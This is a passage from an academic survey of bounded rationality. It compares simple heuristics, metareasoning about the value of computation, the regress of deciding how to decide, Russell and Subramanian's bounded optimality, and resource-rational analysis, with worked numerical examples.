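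Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, found a way to make the choice of prior strength less important. Standard methods pull the weights towards zero, and pulling too hard leaves a model little better than guessing. They pulled the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best instead, so a model with too strong a prior becomes a reasonable heuristic. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training comparisons each, these models did well at every strength. This makes the heuristic a good starting point for a learner that can still adjust its weights as data come in.

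Reusing these data sets is a weakness, because researchers can become too familiar with which methods suit them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also followed earlier practice by splitting each attribute at its median, so that a house is only "large" or "small". This removes detail that regression could have used, which probably helps the simple rules.

Parpart and colleagues set aside how much computation each model needs. They accept that the intermediate models may require too much of it for a brain, which might use heuristics as an efficient approximation. Heuristics would then be a compromise between accuracy and effort, which is the view Gigerenzer set out to replace.

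### A rule that stopped working

The survey points out that the formula for bias and variance assumes that new cases come from the same stable population as the old ones. The contests usually satisfy this assumption, because researchers split one data set into a part for learning and a part for testing. They therefore show how well rules predict when probabilities are unknown but stable. They provide much less evidence about uncertainty in the survey's strict sense, where things can happen that nobody has listed.

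Elections are closer to that kind of uncertainty. One of the survey's main examples is the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a tallying rule for American presidential elections. It has 13 true-or-false statements, such as that the party in power is running the sitting president. If six or more are false, the rule predicts that the party will lose. The survey credits it with predicting every election since 1984, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls and prediction markets favoured Hillary Clinton. Gigerenzer (2022) also used the keys to show that a simple count can be highly accurate.

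In September 2024, American University (2024) announced Lichtman's prediction that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won. According to FOX 29's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), Lichtman blamed misinformation and said that the keys depend on a "rational, pragmatic electorate". If that explanation is right, the rule failed because its environment had changed, which is when simple rules are supposed to be most robust.

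One miss doesn't discredit the rule, but its earlier successes were never strong evidence for it. *The Keys to the White House*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, counts nine correct predictions in eleven elections, and notes disputes about how to score 2000 and 2016, when the winner lost the popular vote. Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine of eleven right about 3% of the time, so among 30 people doing this, at least one would probably have a record this good. Some of the keys also require judgement, so the record partly measures Lichtman's skill in applying them.

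### Choosing a rule for an environment

Gigerenzer and colleagues don't claim that any one heuristic is best everywhere. More generally, *Cognitive success* explains that no method of prediction is reliable in every possible environment, so it makes sense to look for methods that suit particular ones. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan's *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations* accordingly treats ecological rationality as the prescriptive part of their programme, and the study of which heuristics people use as the descriptive part.

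This is more useful to a designer than advice to accept something good enough. Take-the-best and the bank tree are precise enough to program, and accuracy on new cases is a clear test. However, higher scores are better on this test, so a designer who uses it is looking for the most accurate rule available. The designer also has to know which rule suits the environment before relying on it, which Artinger and colleagues say takes careful study.

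The environment may also change in response to the rule. The leverage ratio was a weaker warning sign among American banks, which already faced a legal limit on it. *Taking uncertainty seriously* warns that other indicators may become less predictive once regulators start watching them.

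## The view that an agent should weigh the value of further thinking

Take-the-best stops at the first difference it finds between two options, even when the choice is as important as which house to buy. Other researchers, many of them in artificial intelligence, think an agent should decide how much to think the same way it decides everything else, by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. It should keep thinking as long as it expects the improvement in its choice to outweigh the time and computation required, and then act. They call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

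### Type II rationality

The British statistician I. J. Good suggested controlling a chess program's search in this way in 1968, and in 1971 he distinguished two standards of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. Russell and Subramanian quote Good's definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". They also quote Simon, who wrote in 1976 of finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

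Deciding whether to think further resembles deciding whether to wait for another offer in McCall's job search model. The difference is that a job seeker learns something new about the world from each offer, while a computation only works out what the agent's information already implies. Strict expected utility theory assumes the agent already knows all these implications, so computation would have no value. Metareasoning drops that assumption, and the agent treats the result of a computation it has not yet run as unknown, much as a shopper treats the price in a shop not yet visited.

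### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a formula around 1990. Let μᵢ be the agent's current estimate of the expected utility of act *i*. An agent that stops now takes the act with the highest estimate, so stopping is worth max μᵢ. The value of a computation *C* is then

VOC(*C*) = E[max μᵢ when the agent finally stops] − max μᵢ now − E[cost of *C* and any later computations]

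where E means the expected value. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the definition assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way after *C*. It should run the computation with the highest value, or act if none has a positive value.

To use the formula exactly, the agent would have to foresee every computation it might run later. Russell and Wefald's simplification is to pretend that *C* will be the last:

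VOC₁(*C*) = E[max μᵢ after *C*] − max μᵢ now − cost of *C*

Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, and estimates that move A wins 60% of the time and move B 50%. Analysing B takes time worth 0.02 on this scale. The analysis has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate for B to 80%, and otherwise lowers it to 40%. The program will play B in the first case and A in the second, so the estimate for the move it plays will average 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. The one-step value is 0.65 − 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the analysis is worth running. If the analysis could only move the estimate for B to 42% or 58%, the program would play A whatever the result, and the one-step value would be −0.02.

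The simplification fails when it takes more than one computation to change the agent's choice. Suppose a familiar move wins 70% of the time, and the program treats every winning rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for an unfamiliar move. It can simulate games that start with the unfamiliar move, with a penalty of 0.001 for each simulation. Its estimate of that move's winning rate is 1/2 before any simulation, 2/3 after one win and 3/4 after two wins in a row. One simulation can't lift the estimate above 70%, so a program following the one-step rule plays the familiar move immediately. But a program that simulates once, and again if the first game is a win, has a one-in-three chance of finding that the unfamiliar move looks 5 percentage points better. The average gain is about 0.017, and the average penalty is only 0.0015.

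Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends another computation, the best possible rule also continues. In their tests with 25 options, lowering the penalty for each computation eventually stopped improving the one-step rule's results, because the rule quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. A rule that considered any number of further computations, but about only one option at a time, did much better.

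### Anytime algorithms

Metareasoning is simplest when the agent has one method and only has to decide how long to run it. An *anytime algorithm* is a method the agent can stop at any moment and that gives better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy used this name in 1988, while Eric Horvitz called such methods "flexible". Many game-playing programs, for example, search one move ahead, then two, then three, so they always have a move ready when time runs out. A *performance profile* describes how the expected quality of the answer grows with running time.

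Suppose the quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), and each unit of time costs 0.1. Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The agent wants to maximise

1 − e^(−*t*) − 0.1*t*

Further thought raises quality at the rate e^(−*t*), while the time it takes lowers the net result at the rate 0.1. The agent should therefore stop when e^(−*t*) = 0.1, which happens at *t* = ln 10, or about 2.3. The quality is then 0.9, and the net result is 0.9 − 0.23 = 0.67.

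A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.9 would stop at the same moment, but someone would have to supply the 0.9, whereas here it follows from the profile and the cost of time. With this profile, the best stopping level is 1 minus the cost of a unit of time. If that cost is 0.01, the agent should think for 4.6 units and stop at 0.99. If it is 0.5, the agent should stop at 0.5, after 0.7 units. If it is 1 or more, the agent shouldn't think at all.

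### When the profile is unknown

The calculation requires knowing how fast the answer improves. Suppose problems vary in difficulty, so that quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is large for easy problems and small for hard ones. Each unit of time still lowers the net result by 0.1. The last three columns give the net result for an agent that knows *r*, for one that always thinks for 2.3 units, and for a satisficer that thinks until quality reaches 0.9.

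| Speed *r* | Best time | Knows *r* | Always 2.3 units | Waits for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −3.71 |

The best thinking time rises with difficulty at first, then falls to zero for the hardest problem, where the answer improves too slowly to make thinking worthwhile. The satisficer does well on the easy problems but very badly on the hardest one, where it takes 46 units of time to reach its standard. An agent that doesn't know which problem it faces is much safer with a time limit than with a fixed standard, although a satisficer that lowered its standard after a while would also avoid the worst losses.

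The agent could also monitor its own progress. After half a unit of time, quality would be 0.92 on the easiest problem and 0.02 on the hardest, so a single check would distinguish them. This works only if the agent can measure quality. A route planner can calculate the length of its current route, but may have no way to estimate how much shorter the best one would be.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) studies agents with incomplete knowledge of how well their own problem-solving works, including in high-stakes medical decisions. It judges a computation by how the result might change the probabilities that bear on the decision. Suppose a program currently puts the chance of an infection at 30%, and a doctor should treat the patient if it is above 20%. Refining that estimate is useful only if the new figure might fall below 20%. The program has to guess how likely this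 is from its past performance, and the paper proposes improving these guesses with experience, partly by analysing old problems when nothing urgent is happening.

### Thinking about thinking as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues describe choosing a sequence of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another. The agent's *state* is the list of results it has computed so far. In each state, the agent can run another computation or stop. Running another computation reduces its total reward and leads to a new state that depends on the result. If it stops, it receives the expected utility of whichever act now looks best. A solution is a rule for what to do in every state.

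This makes the problem precise, but the new problem can be far larger than the original. Suppose a program has ten possible moves and time for up to 20 simulated games, each of which ends in a win or a loss. Its state is the number of wins and losses for each move, which gives about 138 billion possible states. Working out the ideal way to allocate the simulations would take much longer than simply running all 20 and playing the move that looks best, which might take a fraction of a second.

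In some of these problems, there is a limit to how much computation the best rule will use. If the program knows that its familiar move wins 70% of the time, and each simulation of the unfamiliar move reduces its utility by 0.001, Hay and colleagues' results imply that the best rule never runs more than 207 simulations. In general, the utility that the best rule loses to computation is, on average, no more than perfect information would be worth.

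In a particular case, the program can spend more on simulations than the decision is worth. Suppose the familiar move wins half its games, while the unfamiliar one wins either a third or two thirds, with equal probability. Knowing which would be worth about 0.083. After 42 simulated wins and 42 losses, the program has spent 0.084. But the wins and losses cancel out, so it knows only as much about the move as it did at the start, and it can't get the 0.084 back. If the first simulation was worth running, so is the next one. The best rule is therefore not certain to stop within any fixed number of simulations, although very long runs are unlikely.

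Weitzman's rule for Pandora's boxes makes a similar problem manageable by giving each box a score that depends only on that box. Hay and colleagues show that this doesn't work for computations in general. Suppose plan A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, plan B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the exact value of either plan subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. If there is a third plan worth 0, the agent should examine A first. If the third plan is worth 1, it should examine B first. Separate scores for A and B can't produce this reversal, because they would stay the same when only the third plan changes. Unlike in Weitzman's problem, the agent can carry out a plan without examining it.

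Approximate metareasoning can still be useful. Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a program that plays Go by simulating games, so that at the start of each search it chose simulations by their estimated value. The program stopped searching when that value became too low and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. However, both programs had the same number of simulations, not the same amount of time, so the result doesn't account for the time spent deciding which simulations to run.

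### The regress

The main objection to metareasoning is that choosing how long to think itself takes thought, which an agent with limited time has to ration too.

In the worked case, an agent that guessed it should think for 2 units of time would have had a net result of 0.665, compared with 0.670 for the best thinking time. Calculating the best time would therefore have gained it only 0.005, and if the calculation took more than a twentieth of a unit, the agent should have kept its guess. But to know this, it would have had to compare its guess with the best time, which requires the calculation it was trying to avoid.

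Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the general problem with the example of saving for retirement. The first decision, D₀, is how much money to save this year. Since the saver has to deliberate, a fuller description of the decision, D₁, includes ways of deliberating about how much to save. The saver also has to choose among those, so D₂ includes ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on without end. Each description improves on the one before for the same reason, so it is hard to justify stopping at any of them.

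This causes trouble for agents and for theorists. An agent that had to justify every piece of thinking with some earlier thinking would never begin. A theorist who says that people optimise "once thinking costs are counted" has not counted the thinking that this larger optimisation requires. Mongin (2000) writes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost." It also seems odd to suppose that someone who can't solve D₀ can solve D₁, which is usually harder. Gigerenzer and colleagues make this complaint about theories that add search costs to an optimisation problem, since the agent may then need even more knowledge and computation.

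Mongin calls an infinite regress harmless if, from some level on, all the higher levels recommend the same decision. Whether this happens depends on the costs. In Mongin's example, a firm must decide how much to produce at each possible wage, and pays programmers to work out the answer. A rule with a different answer for each wage costs more to run than one that always gives the same answer, so at today's wage the firm would do better with a fixed rule that happens to give today's right answer. But choosing the right fixed rule for each wage is itself a rule with many answers, so the same argument applies to it at the next level. In this model, the regress is harmless only if the best output is the same at every wage.

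Mongin's model shows that a harmful regress is possible, but it relies on a particular assumption about costs at every level. When that assumption doesn't hold, the higher levels might soon stop making any difference.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, extends the regress beyond every finite level. In the model, the agent's options include every way of improving its own understanding of its options, and the agent chooses the one that seems best to it. Lipman concludes that an agent with limited rationality can consistently be described as choosing optimally, as long as "optimal" means best by the agent's own understanding. This answers the charge of contradiction but does not explain how an agent with two minutes to spare should divide them between thinking and planning how to think. Thorstad also doubts that such elaborate problems have much to do with those that real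 agents face.

Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. How much to save, how to deliberate about saving, and how to choose a way of deliberating are different problems, and each can have its own best answer. At very high levels, the best answer may be to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation is unlikely to benefit anyone.

This separation also explains how a good policy for thinking can produce a bad answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that people are slower and less confident on problems like this than on similar ones without a tempting wrong answer, so they have some sense that they may be mistaken. Checking every quick answer would catch the error, but it would also waste much time on right answers. So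 a policy of checking only when the doubt is strong enough can be reasonable, even though it sometimes lets a wrong answer through.

Thorstad's view removes the need to solve all the levels at once. But it only describes what a good answer at each level would be, so an agent still needs a way to find one.

### A fixed rule at the top

The simplest way to stop the regress is to give the agent a rule that it follows without first considering whether to follow it. A chess program that always thinks for 30 seconds doesn't deliberate about how long to think. Similarly, a more flexible program can calculate the one-step value of computation before each simulation without ever calculating whether that step is worthwhile.

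Mongin agrees that such a rule ends the regress, but points out that the agent is then no longer optimising in the full sense. The rule may also be "grossly inefficient". For example, 30 seconds of thought is wasted on a forced move and may be far too little for the move that decides the game.

The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that the agent should satisfice at this point, by choosing some level at which to stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that satisficing raises the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the aspiration level, the order of search and the rule for changing the level, and people often deliberate about all three. This is a good reply to the claim that satisficing is specially protected from the regress, but an agent can still start with an aspiration level and use it without deliberating, just as the chess program uses its 30 seconds. Any procedure can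 end the regress in this way. It is harder to find one that works well, and the agent can't do that by deliberating at the moment of choice.

### Learning when to stop

An agent that faces many similar problems can find a good rule by trial and error. An improvement of 0.005 per problem isn't worth much calculation for one problem, but over 10,000 problems it adds up to 50. *Learning to select computations* takes this approach because calculating the best rule is intractable. Hay and colleagues did a simple version of this for their Go program, playing trial games with different stopping thresholds and keeping one that won often.

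Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested whether neural networks can learn such a rule. Each network predicted a series of yes-or-no labels that seemed to follow a simple pattern. When some labels broke the pattern, the network could accept a penalty to switch to a method that considered more complicated patterns. The best response to the same surprising labels could depend on the size of the penalty and the number of predictions left. In one case, with a penalty of 4 and 30 predictions left, the best decision was to wait if the next label would help distinguish the possible explanations, and to switch immediately if it wouldn't.

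Li and colleagues found that paying was worthwhile only when the expected improvement across the remaining predictions exceeded the price. This was usually not yet true when the complicated pattern first became the more likely explanation. Small networks trained only to get a high total score learned to make this comparison nearly as well as an exact calculation, without being shown the correct decisions.

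The networks had an advantage because their training problems came from the same source as the test problems. Small general-purpose language models without such training mostly failed to judge whether the improvement justified more thinking, unless they were told how large the improvement would be and had time to reason. A learned stopping rule may therefore work poorly on unfamiliar problems. Learning also takes computation, and someone has to decide how much of it to do.

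### Leaving the optimisation to the designer

Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs over all the situations they may face. They argue that it is a mistake to look for the best computations for one decision at a time, because this leaves out the time spent choosing them and so makes a quick, imperfect way of choosing always seem worse than a perfect one. Their comparison explains why a rough method can be the right one, such as the simple and nearly practical method Good himself proposed for chess, which was far from choosing the best computations. A program that spends little time on metareasoning, and does it roughly, may win more games than one that does it perfectly and runs out of time.

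This comparison already counts the time the program spends on every level of thinking, because all of it uses the same clock. The program doesn't have to work out whether its own design is good, since the designer can do the difficult calculations in advance and the program can reuse the results. It might store only a stopping level of 0.9, which would make it a satisficer whose aspiration level the designer had worked out.

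Designers also have limited time and have to decide when to stop looking for a better program, so the regress returns if they must also optimise the design process. But Russell and Subramanian's proposed standard, the best program that a given machine can run, applies to the finished program, however it was found. The standard isn't circular even if a designer falls short of it or doesn't know how close a program comes to it.

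## The view that the standard is the best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian chose this standard after considering three others. In tournament chess, for example, a player who runs out of time loses. *Perfect rationality* requires a chess program to play the best move at every instant, given what it has observed so far, which no real program can do. *Calculative rationality* requires the program to arrive eventually at the move that was best when it started thinking. A program that searches every line to the end of the game has this property, but it would lose on time long before it finished. Delay can do more harm outside chess. An essay on Edge gives the example of someone who needs more than a few seconds to decide to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car.

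*Metalevel rationality* requires the best combination of computations and action for each decision. Finding that combination is often harder than choosing the action alone. *Bounded optimality* requires only that the program do at least as well overall as any other program the computer could run.

Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality because designers control programs, and every move and every computation comes from a program. A standard for moves or computations can require behavior that no program produces. If an agent had to make only one decision in one situation, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality would coincide. In an interview, *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell went further, saying that "rational action" makes no sense for a system with limited computation and that one can ask only how to configure the system to do best on average.

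### The definition

The definition needs a machine *M*, a set of environments with a probability *p*(*E*) for each, and a utility function *U* that scores everything that happens. The value of a program *l* is its average score:

*V*(*l*, *M*) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *U*(what happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*)

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value. The formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because acting late lowers the program's value. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program doesn't have to contain it. For example, a chess program could be bounded-optimal without representing tournament points.

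A best program exists because the machine is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but each has an average score, and a finite list of scores must have a highest one, though several programs may share it. With infinitely many programs, there might be no best one, just as there is no best day to drink Pollock's EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever.

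This argument proves that a best program exists but doesn't show which program it is. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program for such a computer.

### Three programs and a deadline

A much smaller case can be solved completely. Suppose a robot arm has to take one part from a tray of six. The quality of each part is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and measuring a part takes one second. A part taken after the deadline is worth nothing. The machine can run only three programs:

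- Grab the first part without measuring it.
- Measure the parts in turn and take the first that scores at least 70. If the first three all fall short, take the fourth without measuring it.
- Measure all six and take the best.

| Program | Deadline 0.5 seconds | Deadline 3.5 seconds | Deadline 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the first | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Satisfice at 70 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| Measure all six | 0 | 0 | 86 |

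With a deadline of 3.5 seconds, the satisficing program is bounded-optimal because it happens to get the highest average score of any program the machine can run. The specification defines the best program by its average score and doesn't mention an aspiration level. With a longer or shorter deadline, a different program scores highest.

The same test can rank aspiration levels. A satisficer that held out for 95 would average 57, while one using the best fixed level, 63, would average just under 74. Simon said that comparing decision procedures required a broader criterion of this kind.

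The result depends on which programs the machine can run. If it could also measure three parts and take the best of them, that program would average 75 and beat every satisficer of this kind. If the parts moved past on a belt and the arm couldn't go back for one it had refused, it couldn't run that program. The best program it could run would then be a satisficer whose level falls from 69.5 to 62.5 to 50, calculated in the same way as the house seller's acceptance prices, and it would average 74.

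### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied the definition to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine scores 1 for a correctly sorted letter, 0 for a misread one, and something in between for sending a letter to a reject bin. It has to finish with each letter by the time the next one arrives, and it doesn't know in advance when that will be.

The machine reads codes with neural networks, and slower networks are more accurate. In the simulation, a network that runs for one second reads 59% of codes correctly, and one that runs for five seconds reads 99%. If the machine knows how long it has, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. When the time is uncertain, it can do better by running a quick network first and then a slower one. If the next letter arrives before the slower network finishes, the machine already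 has a fairly good answer and doesn't have to reject the current letter.

With 40 networks to choose from, there are about a trillion ways to select some of them and run them in order of accuracy. Russell and Subramanian devised a method that finds the best sequence without checking every possible sequence. In the simulation, the best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. It also performed better than the single network when the gaps between letters varied more.

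The proof covers only programs that run ready-made networks in a fixed order, so another kind of program might sort the mail better on the same chip. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they produced only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the choice of programs is wider.

### A weaker standard

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same in their definition of *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* has this property if there is a constant *k* such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above some minimum,

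*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

Here *kM* is a machine *k* times faster than *M*, and *V*\* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity *n*. The program would match any rival if it ran on a machine *k* times faster, and the same *k* is enough however complex the environment becomes. The definition doesn't limit *k*, which could be a million. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

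The weaker standard lets a designer build one program for many deadlines. The program runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline. Suppose the deadline is five seconds. The methods for one, two, four and eight seconds take at most 15 seconds in total on the original machine, or 3.75 on the faster one, and the eight-second method is at least as good as any method that can finish in five seconds on the original machine.

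If there is no deadline but an answer loses value with every second, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level equal to the quality that the best program would reach under the same time penalty. The program stops at the first answer that meets this level, which they prove makes it asymptotically bounded-optimal. So a satisficing program can meet the standard they proposed instead of satisficing. But calculating the level requires knowing how well the best program would do.

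### Human minds as the machine

Psychologists have adopted the standard to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the brain as the machine and ask which of the methods it can carry out would serve a person best. For a single decision, the best heuristic *h* is the one with the highest value of

E[*u*(result of using *h*)] − E[cost of using *h*]

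where E is the expected value and *u* is the person's utility. The cost is what the person gives up by spending time, memory and attention on this decision instead of on others.

This looks like Stigler's rule for shoppers with mental effort added, but the person doesn't have to do the calculation. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, people already have good methods for most decisions from evolution, learning and childhood development, and they use those. This avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Since evolution and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect these methods to be perfect. They also give a version of the formula for a person who knows little about the environment. In that version, the best heuristic is the one that does best on average across all environments that fit what the person knows.

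A researcher who uses resource-rational analysis first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then assumes a set of mental operations and how much time or effort each one takes, and works out the best method that uses them. Finally, the researcher compares this method with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

### Why an estimate stays near its starting point

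In anchoring, one of the best-known biases in psychology, people's estimates stay too close to the first number they had in mind. Suppose two people are estimating a quantity whose true value is 100, one starting from 60 and the other from 140. Each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the time it takes is as bad as 4 points of error.

| Adjustments | Error left | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
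| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |

Both should stop after three adjustments, with estimates of 95 and 105. These estimates are biased towards the starting points, but removing the bias would take more time than the added accuracy is worth. If time were twice as valuable, they should stop after two adjustments, at 90 and 110. If errors mattered twice as much, they should make four adjustments.

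*Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder's summary of his doctoral thesis, describes a more realistic model of this kind. It adjusts an estimate at random and accepts or rejects each adjustment by a rule that eventually removes the influence of the starting point. In one illustration that influence had vanished after 250 adjustments, but the optimal number of adjustments was much smaller. The model predicted that anchoring should increase when the penalty for taking time is larger and decrease when the penalty for errors is larger, and two experiments confirmed both predictions. These results are good evidence that people trade accuracy against time, but weaker evidence that they do so in the best possible way, because anyone who tries harder when more is at stake would show the same changes.

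A more specific prediction concerns satisficing. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best strategy in a task where participants chose among several bets whose pay-offs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Participants knew how likely each colour was, but had to uncover the pay-offs one at a time. When the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the search found a strategy that nobody had described before: look only at the pay-offs for the most likely colour, and take the first bet that pays enough. In one version, where the highest possible pay-off was $0.25 and each look cost the equivalent of $0.01, it was best to take the first bet that paid at least about $0.16 for that colour. In a later experiment, people often used this strategy when it was optimal.

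### Finding the best program

One objection is that nobody can search through 2 to the power of 67 million programs, so the standard seems as far out of reach as perfect chess. Defenders can reply that some program is certain to meet the standard, but designers still need a way to find that program.

The best program can be found when the class of programs is small enough, as the mail sorter shows. Russell and Subramanian also prove that learning can come close. Suppose that, for every running time, a learning method produces a network within 1 percentage point of the best and estimates its accuracy to within 1 point. The finished mail-sorting program will then be within 3 points of the best sequence. The proof allows for a small chance that the learning goes wrong. For larger classes, they expect the best designs to be "rather arcane" and learning to play a large part in finding them.

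Designers who don't have the best program can still use the definition to compare the programs they have. They can run two chess programs on the same computer against the same opponents and see which scores more points. So bounded optimality is more useful for choosing between two designs than for certifying that a design can't be improved.

### Which machine and which environments

Another objection is that a program is best only for a particular machine and a particular set of environments. The robot arm had a different best program for each deadline, and another when the parts moved past on a belt.

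Limits on the machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, the only stable outcome is for both to betray in every round. Abraham Neyman found that an essentially cooperative outcome can be stable if the players are machines with a limited number of internal states. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

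Defenders can reply that sensible design advice should depend on the machine. Asymptotic bounded optimality also makes the standard less sensitive to the machine's speed. Russell and Subramanian suggest that good designs will be fairly stable on machines that are neither so small that every change matters nor so powerful that they can compute perfect decisions, though they call this speculation.

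The environments are harder to deal with, because the designer has to list them and give each a probability. Savage also left this step to judgement in his theory of small worlds. A program that does best on average over the wrong list may do badly in practice, and it can't be tested on situations that nobody has thought of. Lieder and Griffiths recognise a similar danger in their own field, where a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. When they wrote in 2020, researchers had applied their method for discovering heuristics only to laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure, and Gigerenzer's case for simple rules is strongest outside such tasks.

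### Whether costs can excuse anything

For theories of human thinking, the most serious objection is that a researcher might explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable costs. In the anchoring example, three adjustments are optimal if each costs between 2.5 and 5 points, two if each costs between 5 and 10, one if it costs between 10 and 20, and none if it costs more than 20. A researcher can therefore find a cost that makes the person's stopping point optimal, wherever it is. Russell made a similar point in 2017, remarking that with enough assumptions, one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program that suits their hardware.

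Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper. They pointed out that the paper uses different limits for different parts of the mind, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and the number of variables for reasoning. They warned that without "constraints on what counts as a constraint", researchers may end up with "just-so" stories. They proposed replacing these limits with a single limit on how much information the mind can store or transmit.

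Lieder and Griffiths replied that a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. They also argued that the limits are real properties of the brain, so researchers should measure them separately. If researchers have to estimate a cost from people's behaviour, they should test whether the model predicts something else. In the anchoring example, a person who makes three adjustments must have a cost between 2.5 and 5. The model then predicts exactly four adjustments if errors become twice as important, so making three again would contradict it. Lieder and Griffiths concede that their models can be hard to falsify in practice because such measurements are difficult.

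Some studies have found people falling short of the standard, which would be impossible if researchers always adjusted the assumed penalty for computation to fit people's behaviour. Lieder reports that people choosing between bets were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Other researchers found that people making simple visual judgements gathered too much information before deciding, although psychologists have more often said that people think too little.

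Theorists can adjust their assumptions about the environment as well as those about costs. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that people's memories fail in ways that a limited brain doesn't have to. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that limited capacity alone can't explain these failures, and suggested that human memory may suit the environments in which people evolved rather than those of the twenty-first century. That may be true, but without independent evidence about the earlier environments, it is the kind of explanation that worried Bates and colleagues.

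Lieder and Griffiths answer more broadly that they never set out to prove people rational. They assume that the mind uses its resources well because this narrows the search for explanations, and they agree with another commentator, Dobromir Rahnev, that successful predictions show only that the assumption is useful. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it weakens their suggestion that many supposed biases may not be irrational, which holds only if people are close to optimal given their actual limits.

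The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked why anyone ought to be resource-rational, and how far a person can depart from the ideal before the departure counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths answered the first question by appealing to expected utility theory, since the best feasible mind is the one that gets the most utility over a lifetime. They answered the second by proposing to judge people relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings. Neither reply sets a point at which falling short of the ideal becomes irrational.

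### The debate in 2026

The fullest statement of the view so far is a book by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. In a review with the same title, Ramamoorthy (2026) reports that Lieder and colleagues answer sceptical questions about falsifiability and infinite regress in the first chapter, before the formal material. The book also covers ways to improve people's decisions, but many of the proposed uses, such as models of voting and incentives for group decisions, are plans for future research. According to the review, they acknowledge that the best evidence for the framework's usefulness is still to come.

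The book also discusses machines, for which Russell and Subramanian devised the standard. According to Ramamoorthy, it argues that machine learning has mostly ignored limits on resources by using huge amounts of data and energy, and that deciding what to compute will matter more as those limits start to constrain the field. The book connects this argument to work on systems that decide when a language model should search, plan or simply answer.

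Other researchers are building the limits into formal models of agents. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) note that modellers usually assume an agent with incomplete information forms its beliefs rationally. In their framework, a modeller can also represent how the agent forms memories, and can make the use of mental resources a choice that carries a penalty. They mention that some proposals for AI safety use resource rationality, because the people an AI system should serve have limited abilities and may not have consistent preferences. A modeller using a framework like this must state exactly which limits an agent has, but still has to find out what they are.

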